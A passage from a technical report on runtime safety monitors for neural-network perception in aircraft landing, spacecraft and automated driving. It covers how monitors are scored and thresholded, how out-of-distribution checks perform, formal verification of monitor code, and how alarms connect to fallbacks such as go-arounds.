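4. Label each version by what the vehicle should do. Above 70% accuracy it drives normally, between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it hands over or stops.
5. Divide the labelled images into training and test sets.
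6. Train the monitor to predict the label from the image.
7. Test it.

The monitor chose the right label for 92% of the test images. Always choosing the label for normal driving would have scored 60%, since 15 of the 25 versions had that label. The training and test sets probably contained different versions of the same signs, and the test used only the two simulated effects from training.

The labels describe conditions, not whether the network read each image correctly. In a version where the network is 75% accurate, every image gets the label for normal driving, including the quarter that the network misreads. This monitor is therefore good for deciding whether to keep using the detector in the current weather, but poor at catching a single wrong frame. Like an OOD monitor, it uses only the image, but its labels depend on one network's performance, so a retrained network needs new labels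 and probably a new monitor.

A runway version would need more realistic haze. Vardal and colleagues blend every pixel with a haze colour in the same proportion, but real haze hides distant objects more than near ones, so the proportion should increase with distance within each image. The labels should use position error instead of the share of signs read correctly. The monitor would run a second network on each frame, and that network would need its own learning assurance because it also learns from data.

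### Choosing a combination

The choice depends on the threat that dominates the hazard analysis, the computing power on board and the other sensors available. For the two examples in this report, a reasonable starting point is:

| Dominant threat | Little computing power | Room for more networks | With another sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle outside its permitted approach | No reliable check from the camera alone | No reliable check from the camera alone | Rules on independent position and attitude |
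| Haze, blur or camera faults | Limits on image properties | Monitor trained on degraded images | Second camera, for faults in the first |
| Unfamiliar scene | Box or distance check on internal values | Autoencoder or ensemble | Geofence or list of tested airports |
| Runway missing from the crop | Check on internal features | Second detector | Predicted runway position |
| One corner badly wrong | Integrity check | Ensemble | Integrity check with inertial attitude |
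| All corners wrong together | Consistency over time, for sudden errors only | Ensemble, if the members fail differently | Independent position |

An aircraft with limited computing power could combine rules, image properties and the integrity check, since all three need little more than arithmetic. The integrity check is necessary in this combination because only it examines the network's output.

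The last row is the weakest for an aircraft that has lost GPS. If its inertial sensors have drifted too far to supply an independent position, more camera-based monitors may not help much, because they can all accept a runway of the right shape in the wrong place. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, could at least reveal an error in height.

The spacecraft has no independent measurement of where the satellite is, and usually less computing power. Its operators can check the Sun angle against the planned orbit, and its computer can apply limits to image properties and an integrity check to the known points on the satellite. Eleven visible points would give 22 measurements, 16 more than the six needed to determine the pose. But a mirrored pose of a nearly symmetrical satellite such as Tango may fit those points almost perfectly. The filter's prediction can reject a sudden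 flip to a mirrored pose, but there is no earlier estimate from which to predict the first one. The first estimate therefore needs separate confirmation, for example from several images taken as the viewing angle changes.

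## Setting thresholds and testing the monitors

Most of the monitors in the previous section produce a score, such as a distance, a reconstruction error or a sum of squared differences. A threshold turns the score into a decision to accept or reject. The developer has to choose that threshold, then measure how many errors the monitor still accepts and how many good answers it rejects.

### Three measures

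Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, defined three measures that later runway and driving studies use. In their simplest form, every output is either right or wrong, and for *n* test images:

- Safety gain (SG) = images where the model is wrong and the monitor rejects / *n*
- Residual hazard (RH) = images where the model is wrong and the monitor accepts / *n*
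- Availability cost (AC) = images where the model is right and the monitor rejects / *n*

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, so a monitor can only move errors from one to the other. The monitor's recall, the share of errors it catches, is SG / (SG + RH). Its false alarm rate, the share of correct answers it rejects, is AC / (1 − SG − RH).

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong, RH / (1 − SG − AC), is also useful. A monitor that rejected images at random would lower the residual hazard because the aircraft would use fewer images, but on average it would not change this share. The share is therefore a good test of whether a monitor separates wrong outputs from right ones.

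### Moving the threshold

For example, the integrity check from the previous section has a false alarm rate of e^(−*T*/2) at a threshold *T*. Suppose the detector is wrong on 10% of images, and the unexplained differences on those are three times as large as on the rest. The sum of their squares is then nine times as large, so it exceeds *T* with probability e^(−*T*/18).

| Threshold | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted |
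|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 9.2 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| 4.6 | 7.7% | 2.3% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| 2.0 | 8.9% | 1.1% | 33.1% | 1.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 13.8 to 4.6 reduces residual hazard by about 3 points and availability by 9 points. Lowering it further to 2.0 reduces residual hazard by only another 1.2 points and availability by another 24.

One way to choose a threshold is to decide how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, then minimize the total harm. In this example, if a missed error is 10 times worse, the best threshold is about 4.7. If it is more than 81 times worse, the best threshold is zero, which rejects everything, and the monitor is too weak to justify using the detector.

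The other way to set the threshold is to start from the error budget and work out the resulting availability. Reducing the residual hazard to 0.1% requires a threshold of 0.18, at which the monitor rejects 91% of the correct answers.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, which is the probability that a random wrong output scores higher than a random right one. The monitor in this example has an AUROC of 0.90, but to catch 95% of errors it must reject 63% of correct answers. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, also criticizes AUROC because a deployed detector works at a single threshold. When one of its detectors was set to catch 95% of anomalies, the false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from under 1% to 88%, depending on the anomaly.

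Small changes in a threshold can also have large effects. *ProbGuard* (2025) includes a monitor that intervenes when a self-driving car's predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. On safe drives, its false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The test covered only six scenarios, so the exact percentages mean little, but false alarms would have made the car almost unusable at 0.5, which a developer might have picked as a cautious middle value.

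### The runway test

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to their runway detector and its ODD, OOD and OMS monitors, using their 2,212 ordinary test images. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
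| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%. But they accept only 59.2% of the images, and the detector is still wrong on 17.7% of those. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left a residual hazard of 12.0%, so most of the improvement comes from using fewer images.

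The OMS monitor, which checks the detector's internal values for signs of error, reduces errors the most relative to the availability lost. On its own it brings the share of wrong answers among accepted images to 18.1%, close to the result with all three monitors, while reducing availability only about a fifth as much. The detector is wrong on about 38% of the images the OMS monitor rejects, compared with 21% of those the OOD monitor rejects. The OOD monitor is hardly better than chance here, since the detector is wrong on 20.2% of all images.

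The monitors' combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that each rejected a small share of images at random would also overlap little. The combined availability cost is also close to the sum of the separate costs. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raises the availability cost from 20.3% to 31.1% without changing the share of wrong answers.

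The table slightly understates the ODD monitor's performance. When the aircraft is outside the permitted approach, the safety argument requires the monitor to reject the image even if the detector is right, but the availability cost counts that rejection as a mistake. It is fairer to judge the other two monitors only on the images that the ODD monitor accepts. On those images, they catch about a third of the errors and reject about a quarter of the correct answers.

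The residual hazard of 10.5% is some 30 times higher than even the loosest limit in the error-budget section, which is about 0.3% wrong frames with a tracking filter and independent errors. The comparison is rough because the experiment uses a deliberately small detector and counts boxes that overlap poorly rather than dangerous positions. A better detector would help more than any choice of threshold.

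### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues also applied five kinds of corruption to the same images at three strengths, which gave 33,180 images in all. The ODD monitor can't detect these corruptions because it checks only position and attitude. The results below are for the OOD monitor alone, which checks overall image properties. Again, the last two columns are calculations.

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
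|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 60.0% | 25.5% |
| Mild brightening | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 19.0% | 22.6% |
| Mild defocus blur | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 66.0% | 26.2% |
| Moderate defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 0% | – |
| Moderate frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 80.6% | 40.6% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 0.2% | – |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% | – |

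Under Gaussian noise, which imitates a faulty camera, the monitor rejects 99.8% of images at the mildest level and every image at the two stronger levels. This is clearly right for the strongest noise, where the detector is wrong on most images. But at the mildest level the detector is right on 68% of images, and the monitor rejects nearly all of those too.

Frosted blur, the effect of looking through frosted glass, shows the opposite failure. At the moderate level, the detector is wrong on 38.6% of images, and the OOD monitor lowers the residual hazard only to 32.7%. The detector is wrong slightly more often on the accepted images than on the whole set, so the monitor does worse than rejecting images at random. This is probably because the blur moves pixels locally but barely changes the image's overall statistics. Adding the OMS monitor lowers the residual hazard to 27.5%, but the detector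 is still wrong on about 41% of the accepted images.

Results are similar in mild fog and mild defocus blur, where the detector is no more reliable on the images the monitor accepts than on the rest. The OOD monitor here turns the detector off when the picture looks abnormal, but does little to separate good images from bad ones within one kind of weather.

Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates on corrupted images acceptable because such conditions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a failing camera but less convincing for fog, which can cover every airport within reach. They conclude that availability with monitors in general is still too low for safety-critical use, and that the loss of availability is a major open problem for all three types.

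### Unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for errors

These results bear on a wider dispute about what a monitor should detect. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch a network's errors, and that catching unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute. They paired each of three standard image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images and ran two networks on each pair, for 54 tests. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object. Others were blurred, pixelated or changed in brightness, and others were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the network.

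The simulated perfect OOD detector described in the first section missed some of the network's errors even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object. It missed more with changed or adversarial images, and it also rejected many changed images that the network classified correctly.

The share of errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector catches depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on all images of new objects. If a test set contains 10,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 1 image in 100 in service shows a new object, the same detector catches 100 of the 595 errors in 10,000 images, or 17%. A test set with many unfamiliar images can therefore make an OOD detector look far more useful than it would be in flight.

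The choice of goal also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and got different rankings depending on whether they scored them on catching unfamiliar images or errors. The box method caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. If the goal is to catch errors, a monitor can be improved by fitting it without the training images that the network gets wrong. One network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but leaving out such images raised the box method's average catch rate from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues adopted this step for their runway monitor.

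Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many OOD detectors don't detect unfamiliarity properly. Some treat high uncertainty as a sign of an unfamiliar input, although a familiar image can be ambiguous. Others rely on distance in the network's internal values, although an unfamiliar image can land close to familiar ones. They find that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem. For a safety argument, the second error matters more because the monitor accepts the unfamiliar image, whereas an ambiguous image is often worth rejecting anyway.

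In a recent object-detection test, the two ways of scoring gave very different results. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) checks each detected object with a second, general-purpose vision model and labels the object unfamiliar if that model cannot confirm it. At the chosen threshold, it wrongly labelled 5.00% of familiar objects as unfamiliar. But mistakes by the original detector, such as a wrong class or a box with no object in it, accounted for 4.73 of those 5 percentage points, so nearly all of these "false alarms" would be useful rejections in a safety-critical system.

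OOD detection can still be useful even though unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors and familiar ones sometimes do. Developers can only test a monitor on errors they have examples of, but an OOD monitor needs no examples of failure. In the runway test, it caught nearly all the errors caused by heavy noise, strong defocus and dense fog, while the OMS monitor caught few. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that OOD monitors can detect gradual shifts across many inputs and prompt developers to retrain the model and revise its safety case.

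Guérin and colleagues have the stronger argument about scoring. A developer who claims that a monitor catches errors has to measure how well it catches them, and Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which most OOD-based monitors had many false alarms and many misses when judged that way. But an OOD monitor can support a different claim, that the system uses the detector only in conditions similar to those in which developers tested it. If the monitor rejects a correct answer in thick fog, the system is less available, but nobody had evidence beforehand that the answer would be correct. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection.

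### A driving monitor with readable rules

Engineers can't tell from either kind of monitor which conditions cause perception mistakes. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, try to identify these conditions using fuzzy logic, in which an image can belong to a category to some degree. Their monitor uses eight properties of each image: weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and whether the image is blurry or low in contrast. It uses these to predict whether an object detector will make a mistake.

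During training, the monitor groups similar conditions into "dataclouds", each with a typical example called a prototype. An image's degree of membership in a cloud is 1 / (1 + *d*²/σ²), where *d* is its distance from the prototype and σ is the width of the cloud. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of one width and 0.1 at three widths. Each cloud has a rule of the form "if conditions are like this prototype, expect a mistake" or "expect none". The monitor learns from one image at a time, so developers can update it when they retrain the detector.

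Salvi and colleagues trained it on 6,127 road images and tested it on others from the same dataset. It found ten clouds and marked two as unreliable, one of dark city-street images from clear nights and one of certain city-street images from overcast days. The researchers wrote the reliable clouds into an ODD as permitted conditions and the two unreliable ones as exclusions. An engineer can read and question that list much more easily than a distance in a network's internal values. But each exclusion gives a single set of values, so someone still has to decide how close conditions must be to those values to count as excluded.

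The clouds also supply numbers for a safety argument about a car that has stopped ahead. The detector makes a relevant mistake on at most about 23% of frames in the permitted conditions, after a margin for sampling error. The researchers assume a stopped car every 500 m, a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames a second, so the car covers 1.1 m per frame and meets a stopped car on about 0.22% of frames. If every relevant mistake causes a crash, then:

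P(crash per frame) = 0.23 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 0.0005

At ten frames a second, that is about 18 crashes an hour. This rate would be unacceptable in any safety case, but the calculation deliberately leaves out the tracker, which in the example would have to miss the car on 14 consecutive frames before a crash. The chance of that would be around one in a billion if misses were independent, but in practice one miss often follows another. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on how long runs of misses last, which the evidence from the clouds does not measure.

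As a runtime monitor, the fuzzy system did poorly. The researchers compared it with other classifiers on the validation images inside the ODD:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

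The fuzzy monitor has the lowest availability cost mainly because it rejects only about 3% of images. It catches about 4% of the detector's mistakes. In a separate count of mistakes that could cause a collision with a stopped car, its safety gain was zero and its availability cost was again the lowest. That count probably rests on about a dozen images, too few to rank the monitors. The tables do not support the abstract's claim that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than the alternatives.

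Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the ODD, which already excludes the worst conditions. But the detector still makes mistakes on about 41% of the permitted images, so the monitors had many errors left to catch. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same error rate in every row, yet the totals range from 39.6% to 47.5%. The monitors may not all have been tested on the same images, so small differences between them shouldn't count for much. The method looks more useful for writing and defending an ODD than for rejecting individual images.

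### Counting accidents instead of images

Because an error on one image may do no harm and a false alarm may do a lot, the general form of Guerin and colleagues' measures replaces "right" and "wrong" with scores for what happens to the vehicle afterwards. Safety gain is then the average improvement in the safety score when the monitor is on, and residual hazard is the remaining gap to a perfect detector. Availability cost is the average loss in a separate score for mission progress.

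They tested this on a simulated car that brakes when a pedestrian steps out. The monitor checks image contrast and looks for boxes that appear suddenly, and the car stops at any alarm. Across 53 runs with various image faults, the results were:

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors per image | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

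The monitor catches three-quarters of the errors when scored on individual images, with a small loss of availability. Over whole simulated runs, it prevents half of the accidents but cuts driving time by 80%. The results differ because a false alarm counts as a single frame in the per-image score but ends the whole run in the simulation. This loss of driving time is larger than it need be, because the simulated car never moves again after it stops.

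In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone. The monitor caught 80.5% of the unsafe candidate zones, but the safety gain, measured by where the drone finally landed, was only 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the monitor rejects a good zone, the drone may have no other and have to open its parachute wherever it is. False alarms can therefore reduce safety as well as availability, and on some images the safety gain was negative.

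Some tests of complete systems have gone well. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simulated taxiing test in which four combined monitors stopped a network from ever steering the aircraft off the runway. For the landing example, the developer would have to run the detector, monitors, tracker and go-around logic together on whole approaches, then count dangerous positions and unnecessary go-arounds.

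### Faults in the monitor itself

A monitor can pass its tests and still be faulty, often because its threshold was tuned on the same images used to measure the result. Suppose a developer has 20 images on which the detector fails, and sets the threshold just below the lowest score among them, so the monitor flags all 20 and the measured miss rate is zero. If the next failure comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of 21 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring lowest and being missed, which may be far more than the error budget allows.

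For each monitor with an adjustable threshold, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised its F1 score, which combines recall and precision. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but finding that threshold requires labelled errors, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would perform on new data. A developer should fit the monitor on one set of images, choose the threshold on a second and measure the result on a third, with different runways in each. The section on whole-system safety discusses how many failures the third set must contain.

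A monitor can also miss the same errors as the detector. Under the strongest Gaussian noise in the runway test, the OMS monitor caught only 6% of the detector's errors but rejected 46% of its correct answers, as calculated from Dario and colleagues' figures. This is probably because the noise made the detector miss runways, which left the monitor nothing to check. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors object detection in lidar data, identifies the same weakness in monitors based on confidence. It also reports earlier findings that the first layers of a lidar detector are more informative than the last, which suggests that monitors should check more than the final layer, which the runway monitor uses. An average catch rate can hide a monitor's failure to catch missed objects, so developers should report results for missed and misplaced objects separately.

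Finally, the monitor's code may be wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. An engineer writes the rule in compact form, and Copilot generates C code for the vehicle's computer. A separate tool, CopilotVerifier, then tries to prove that the code implements the rule exactly.

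Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and switches the heating on below 18° and off above 21°. A monitor that averages the last five glide angles would have the same structure. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream. The C program stores only five numbers and overwrites the oldest each time. The proof is a bisimulation, meaning that it matches each state of one program with a state of the other and shows that they stay matched:

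1. At the start, the five stored numbers equal the first five values of the stream. In the example, all are 19.5°.
2. If the two match at any step, whatever the values, they still match after the next reading arrives.
3. At every step, both programs raise the same alarms with the same values.

The programs match at the start, and a match at one step guarantees a match at the next, so they match at every step. Testing could only check particular sequences of temperatures. The tool breaks the argument into small logical statements and passes them to an automatic solver. The thermostat needs 5 statements for the start and 44 for the remaining steps, 30 of which show that the program never reads or writes outside its five storage locations.

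While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and incorrect C code. In one case, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, although Copilot defines it as 0. In a landing monitor, a bug like that could cause an aircraft exactly on the centreline to register as being to one side. NASA's Langley Research Center has used the tool for drone monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supported those flights with the proof, randomised tests, and measurements of time and memory.

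Even with the proof, engineers have to trust the C compiler, the tool's model of what compiled code does, and the code that responds to an alarm. The tool checks the program with compiler optimisation turned off, so if the flight version uses optimisation, they also have to trust that step. For decimal arithmetic, the proof by default shows only that both programs apply the same operations in the same order, so it would not reveal a rounding problem that both share.

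This approach suits monitors made of explicit rules, such as ODD limits, ranges for image properties or the threshold on an integrity check. It does not help with an autoencoder, whose behaviour comes from training. It also does not show that the rule is the right one. If an engineer types the upper glide-angle limit as 8.3° instead of 3.8°, CopilotVerifier will prove that the code enforces 8.3°. Scott and colleagues treat checking the rule itself as a separate task, called validation.

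## Connecting an alarm to a safe response

A monitor can raise a correct alarm and still not prevent an accident. If an aircraft is 5 m above the ground and sinking when the alarm comes, it may hit the ground before it can climb away. The fallback claim therefore needs evidence that a safe action is still possible whenever an alarm might come.

### The time budget for an aborted landing

Several steps have to fit between the moment the position becomes wrong and the last moment at which the aircraft can recover:

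sensing + detection + confirmation + switching + manoeuvre ≤ time to the last point of safe recovery

An example aircraft flies at 70 m/s down a 3° path, so it sinks at 3.66 m/s. In a go-around it accelerates upwards at 1 m/s², and it must stay at least 10 m above the ground. These figures and the times below are illustrative.

| Step | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures and delivers the image | 0.2 s | 0.7 m |
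| Detector and monitor process it | 0.1 s | 0.4 m |
| Monitor confirms the fault over ten more frames | 1.0 s | 3.7 m |
| System switches to the go-around | 0.2 s | 0.7 m |
| Aircraft stops sinking | 3.7 s | 6.7 m |
| Total | 5.2 s | 12.2 m |

The fault must therefore begin while the aircraft is at least 22.2 m high. LARD 2.0 approaches end 280 m before the threshold, where an aircraft on a 3° path is 30.4 m high. This leaves a margin of 8.2 m, or about 2.2 seconds, for an automatic go-around.

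If a pilot needed five seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act, the aircraft would descend another 18.3 m. The fault would then have to begin above 40.5 m, a height the aircraft reaches 473 m before the threshold. With a pilot as the fallback, the developer would have to end the detector's range nearly 200 m earlier.

The budget starts when the position becomes wrong, which may be well before the monitor can detect it. If a slowly growing error has already taken the aircraft 9 m below its path, the spare height is gone before the first step. Cutting confirmation from ten frames to three would save 2.6 m but cause more false alarms.

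### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace runtime assurance, which uses a trusted monitor and fallback, to the Simplex architecture that control researchers proposed in 1998. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can fully verify. The simple controller takes over before the system reaches an unrecoverable state. Lui Sha, one of the developers of Simplex, described this in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity.

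The aviation version is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM is a standards body, and it still lists this second edition, F3269-21, as the active one. The committee wrote it with drones in mind but says that it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. For a runway detector, the parts would be roughly these:

| Part | Job | What engineers have to trust |
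|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Estimates the runway's position | Nothing, as long as the other parts cover its failures |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | That bad data cannot corrupt those parts |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects a response | That it does so in time, wherever the detector may operate |
| Switch | Passes on the selected output | That it always obeys the monitor |
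| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | That it works from every state in which the monitor may call on it |

The trusted parts (the monitor, switch and recovery function) must all meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets for the task the complex function performs. At level A, this is a problem for a neural-network monitor, because EASA will not initially accept machine learning at that level. Explicit rules and the integrity check are better candidates for the monitor.

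Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a coverage rule. Wherever the complex function may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer has to add it or forbid operation there. In the landing example with a pilot as the fallback, the last 200 m of the approach do not meet this rule.

The standard is also meant to let developers update the complex function without repeating much of the certification. This is plausible when the monitor checks the aircraft's own behaviour, such as its speed or bank angle. It is harder to justify when the monitor is tuned to one detector's errors, because a new version of the detector will probably fail on different images.

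### When the untrusted function is perception

A Simplex monitor for a flight controller checks whether the aircraft's state is within a safe region. If the runway detector supplies the position, the monitor relies on the detector's output to catch the detector's errors, which is the circularity noted earlier for the monitoring claim. A fallback that steers by the same position will repeat the detector's error.

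Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that earlier Simplex designs for cars did not address gross perception failures. They list four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

Their fallback uses a different sensor and does a simpler job. A lidar algorithm groups points that stick up from the road, without trying to classify them, because a car has to avoid a solid object whatever it is. The algorithm uses geometry instead of training, so the researchers could work out which obstacles it will always detect. It takes 40 milliseconds per scan on one core of an embedded processor. In simplified form, it detects an obstacle if:

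height ≥ *a* × distance + *b*

Suppose *a* is 0.002 and *b* is 2 cm. The car can then detect a 10 cm obstacle at up to 40 m. With half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s², it can stop within that distance from about 64 km/h. Working the time budget backwards in this way gives the car's speed limit.

The method is harder to apply to landing. A car can brake for anything solid, but an aircraft has to locate a flat runway from kilometres away, and no comparably simple algorithm does that. The aircraft's fallback should therefore be one that doesn't depend on knowing the runway's position, such as a go-around.

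### Comparing the responses

The mildest response that keeps the vehicle safe is usually the best, since stronger ones interrupt the mission and add risks of their own.

| Response | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame and coast on the filter | A good recent estimate | The error grows until good frames return |
| Switch sensors | A sensor that is still working | Both sensors may fail for the same reason |
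| Hand over to a pilot | Time, and something for the pilot to go by | The pilot may be slow or unable to see |
| Go around | Height, engine power and attitude | The aircraft still has to land somewhere |
| Coast away from a satellite | A good position and velocity before the alarm | Small errors grow during the coast |

Coasting suits brief disturbances such as a flash of glare. If the filter's estimate of sideways velocity is wrong by 0.5 m/s, its position estimate drifts by 1 m in two seconds, which is tolerable, but by 10 m in 20 seconds, which is nearly half the distance from the centreline to the edge of a 45 m wide runway.

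*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration that switches between sensors while an aircraft taxis. A neural network estimates the centreline from camera images, and three conventional monitors estimate it separately. The system uses the GPS monitor by default, conventional image processing if GPS is missing or less accurate, and inertial sensors if both are unavailable. It then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt.

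The slow command helps because stopping distance increases with the square of speed. An aircraft that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s but about 6 m from 5 m/s. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. An aircraft on approach does not have this option because it cannot slow down much without stalling.

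If the conventional image processing uses the same camera as the network, a dirty lens or low sun can disable both. Because its algorithm is different, this backup covers mistakes by the network, but not bad images. Fog that obscures the camera's view will usually obscure the pilot's too.

ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, and test programmes often rely on a safety pilot to handle whatever the automation can't. But a safety pilot expects trouble, whereas an airline pilot may have watched hundreds of uneventful approaches. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews go around on only about 3% of the unstable approaches for which airline policy requires it. This figure may not apply to alarms, because the crews were judging the approach as a whole rather than reacting to an alarm. Still, a developer should not assume that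 every alarm will lead to a go-around.

### Switching back

In low sun, a monitor's score may hover around its threshold. If the system returns to the camera as soon as one frame passes, it may switch between the camera and the inertial estimate several times a second, which engineers call chattering. When the two differ by 5 m, each switch moves the apparent centreline by 5 m, and the aircraft weaves as it follows.

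A common remedy is to require more evidence to resume using a sensor than to stop using it. For example, the system could stop using the camera after three bad frames and resume only after 30 good ones. It could also latch, which means staying with the fallback until a stated condition is met. Latching suits a go-around, because abandoning one halfway leaves a crew or autopilot in a worse position than completing it. It is a poor response to a second of glare, because one false alarm would then keep the system on the fallback for the rest of the approach.

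### Go-arounds that add risk

Blajev and Curtis, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, report that, according to crews, one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The risk of losing control is also higher than in other phases of flight. They reviewed 64 go-arounds from accident and serious-incident reports and judged that 43 had created a risk. That share cannot be applied to go-arounds in general, because the sample included only flights that had been investigated. But they also report that a go-around could have prevented 83% of the runway excursions in a 16-year study. They advise going around only when continuing would be riskier.

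Go-arounds are uncommon at present, at one to three per 1,000 flights according to FlightGlobal, and a monitor could easily change that. Suppose the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of the 820 frames in an 82-second approach:

- If one rejected frame triggers a go-around, nearly every approach ends in one.
- If it takes three in a row and false alarms are independent, about 0.8 approaches per 1,000 do.
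- If 1 false alarm in 100 has a lasting cause, such as an unusual runway surface, about 80 per 1,000 do.

Whether 80 false alarms per 1,000 approaches is acceptable depends on how dangerous the go-around is. Suppose the position is wrong on 1 approach in 100,000, and continuing would then cause an accident 1 time in 10. Detecting every such error would prevent one accident per million approaches. If 1 go-around in a million ends in an accident, the false alarms would cause 0.08 accidents per million approaches. But if the aircraft is short of fuel and its other landing aids have failed, the risk of a go-around might be 1 in 10,000. The false alarms would then cause eight accidents for every one that detection prevented.

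These risks are invented, but the comparison matters because the crew would use a backup system when a go-around is least attractive. A developer could reasonably use one alarm rule when the crew has other ways to land and a more tolerant one when it doesn't, provided both are fixed and tested in advance.

### Planning so that a fallback stays available

A fallback that was available a few seconds ago may not be available now. A delivery drone that loses its camera can land if it is over a field, but not if it is over a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) address this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* by changing how the vehicle moves before anything fails. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

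Their method relies on a recovery set, meaning a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the failed perception. For the drone, it could be sitting on the ground away from the road. At each time step, the computer does the following:

1. Take the position from the learned perception and assume that its error is within a stated limit.
2. Plan a normal path, and a fallback path that uses only sensors the engineers trust. Both must begin with the same action.
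3. Check that the fallback stays safe and ends in the recovery set, for every position within the error limit and every expected disturbance, such as wind.
4. Carry out the shared first action.
5. If there is no alarm, plan again. If there is one, follow the rest of the fallback path.

The shared first action keeps the fallback available because, whatever happens during that step, the vehicle has already made the first move of a plan that ends safely. In a simulated road crossing, the drone kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed, and crossed only once it had a fallback that reached the far side. A version that looked for a fallback only after the failure came down on the road.

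Sinha and colleagues set the alarm by applying conformal prediction to whole runs, which avoids treating successive frames as independent. From each calibration run in which perception fails, they take the monitor's score when the error first exceeds the limit. They then choose an alarm rule that catches a stated share of those moments.

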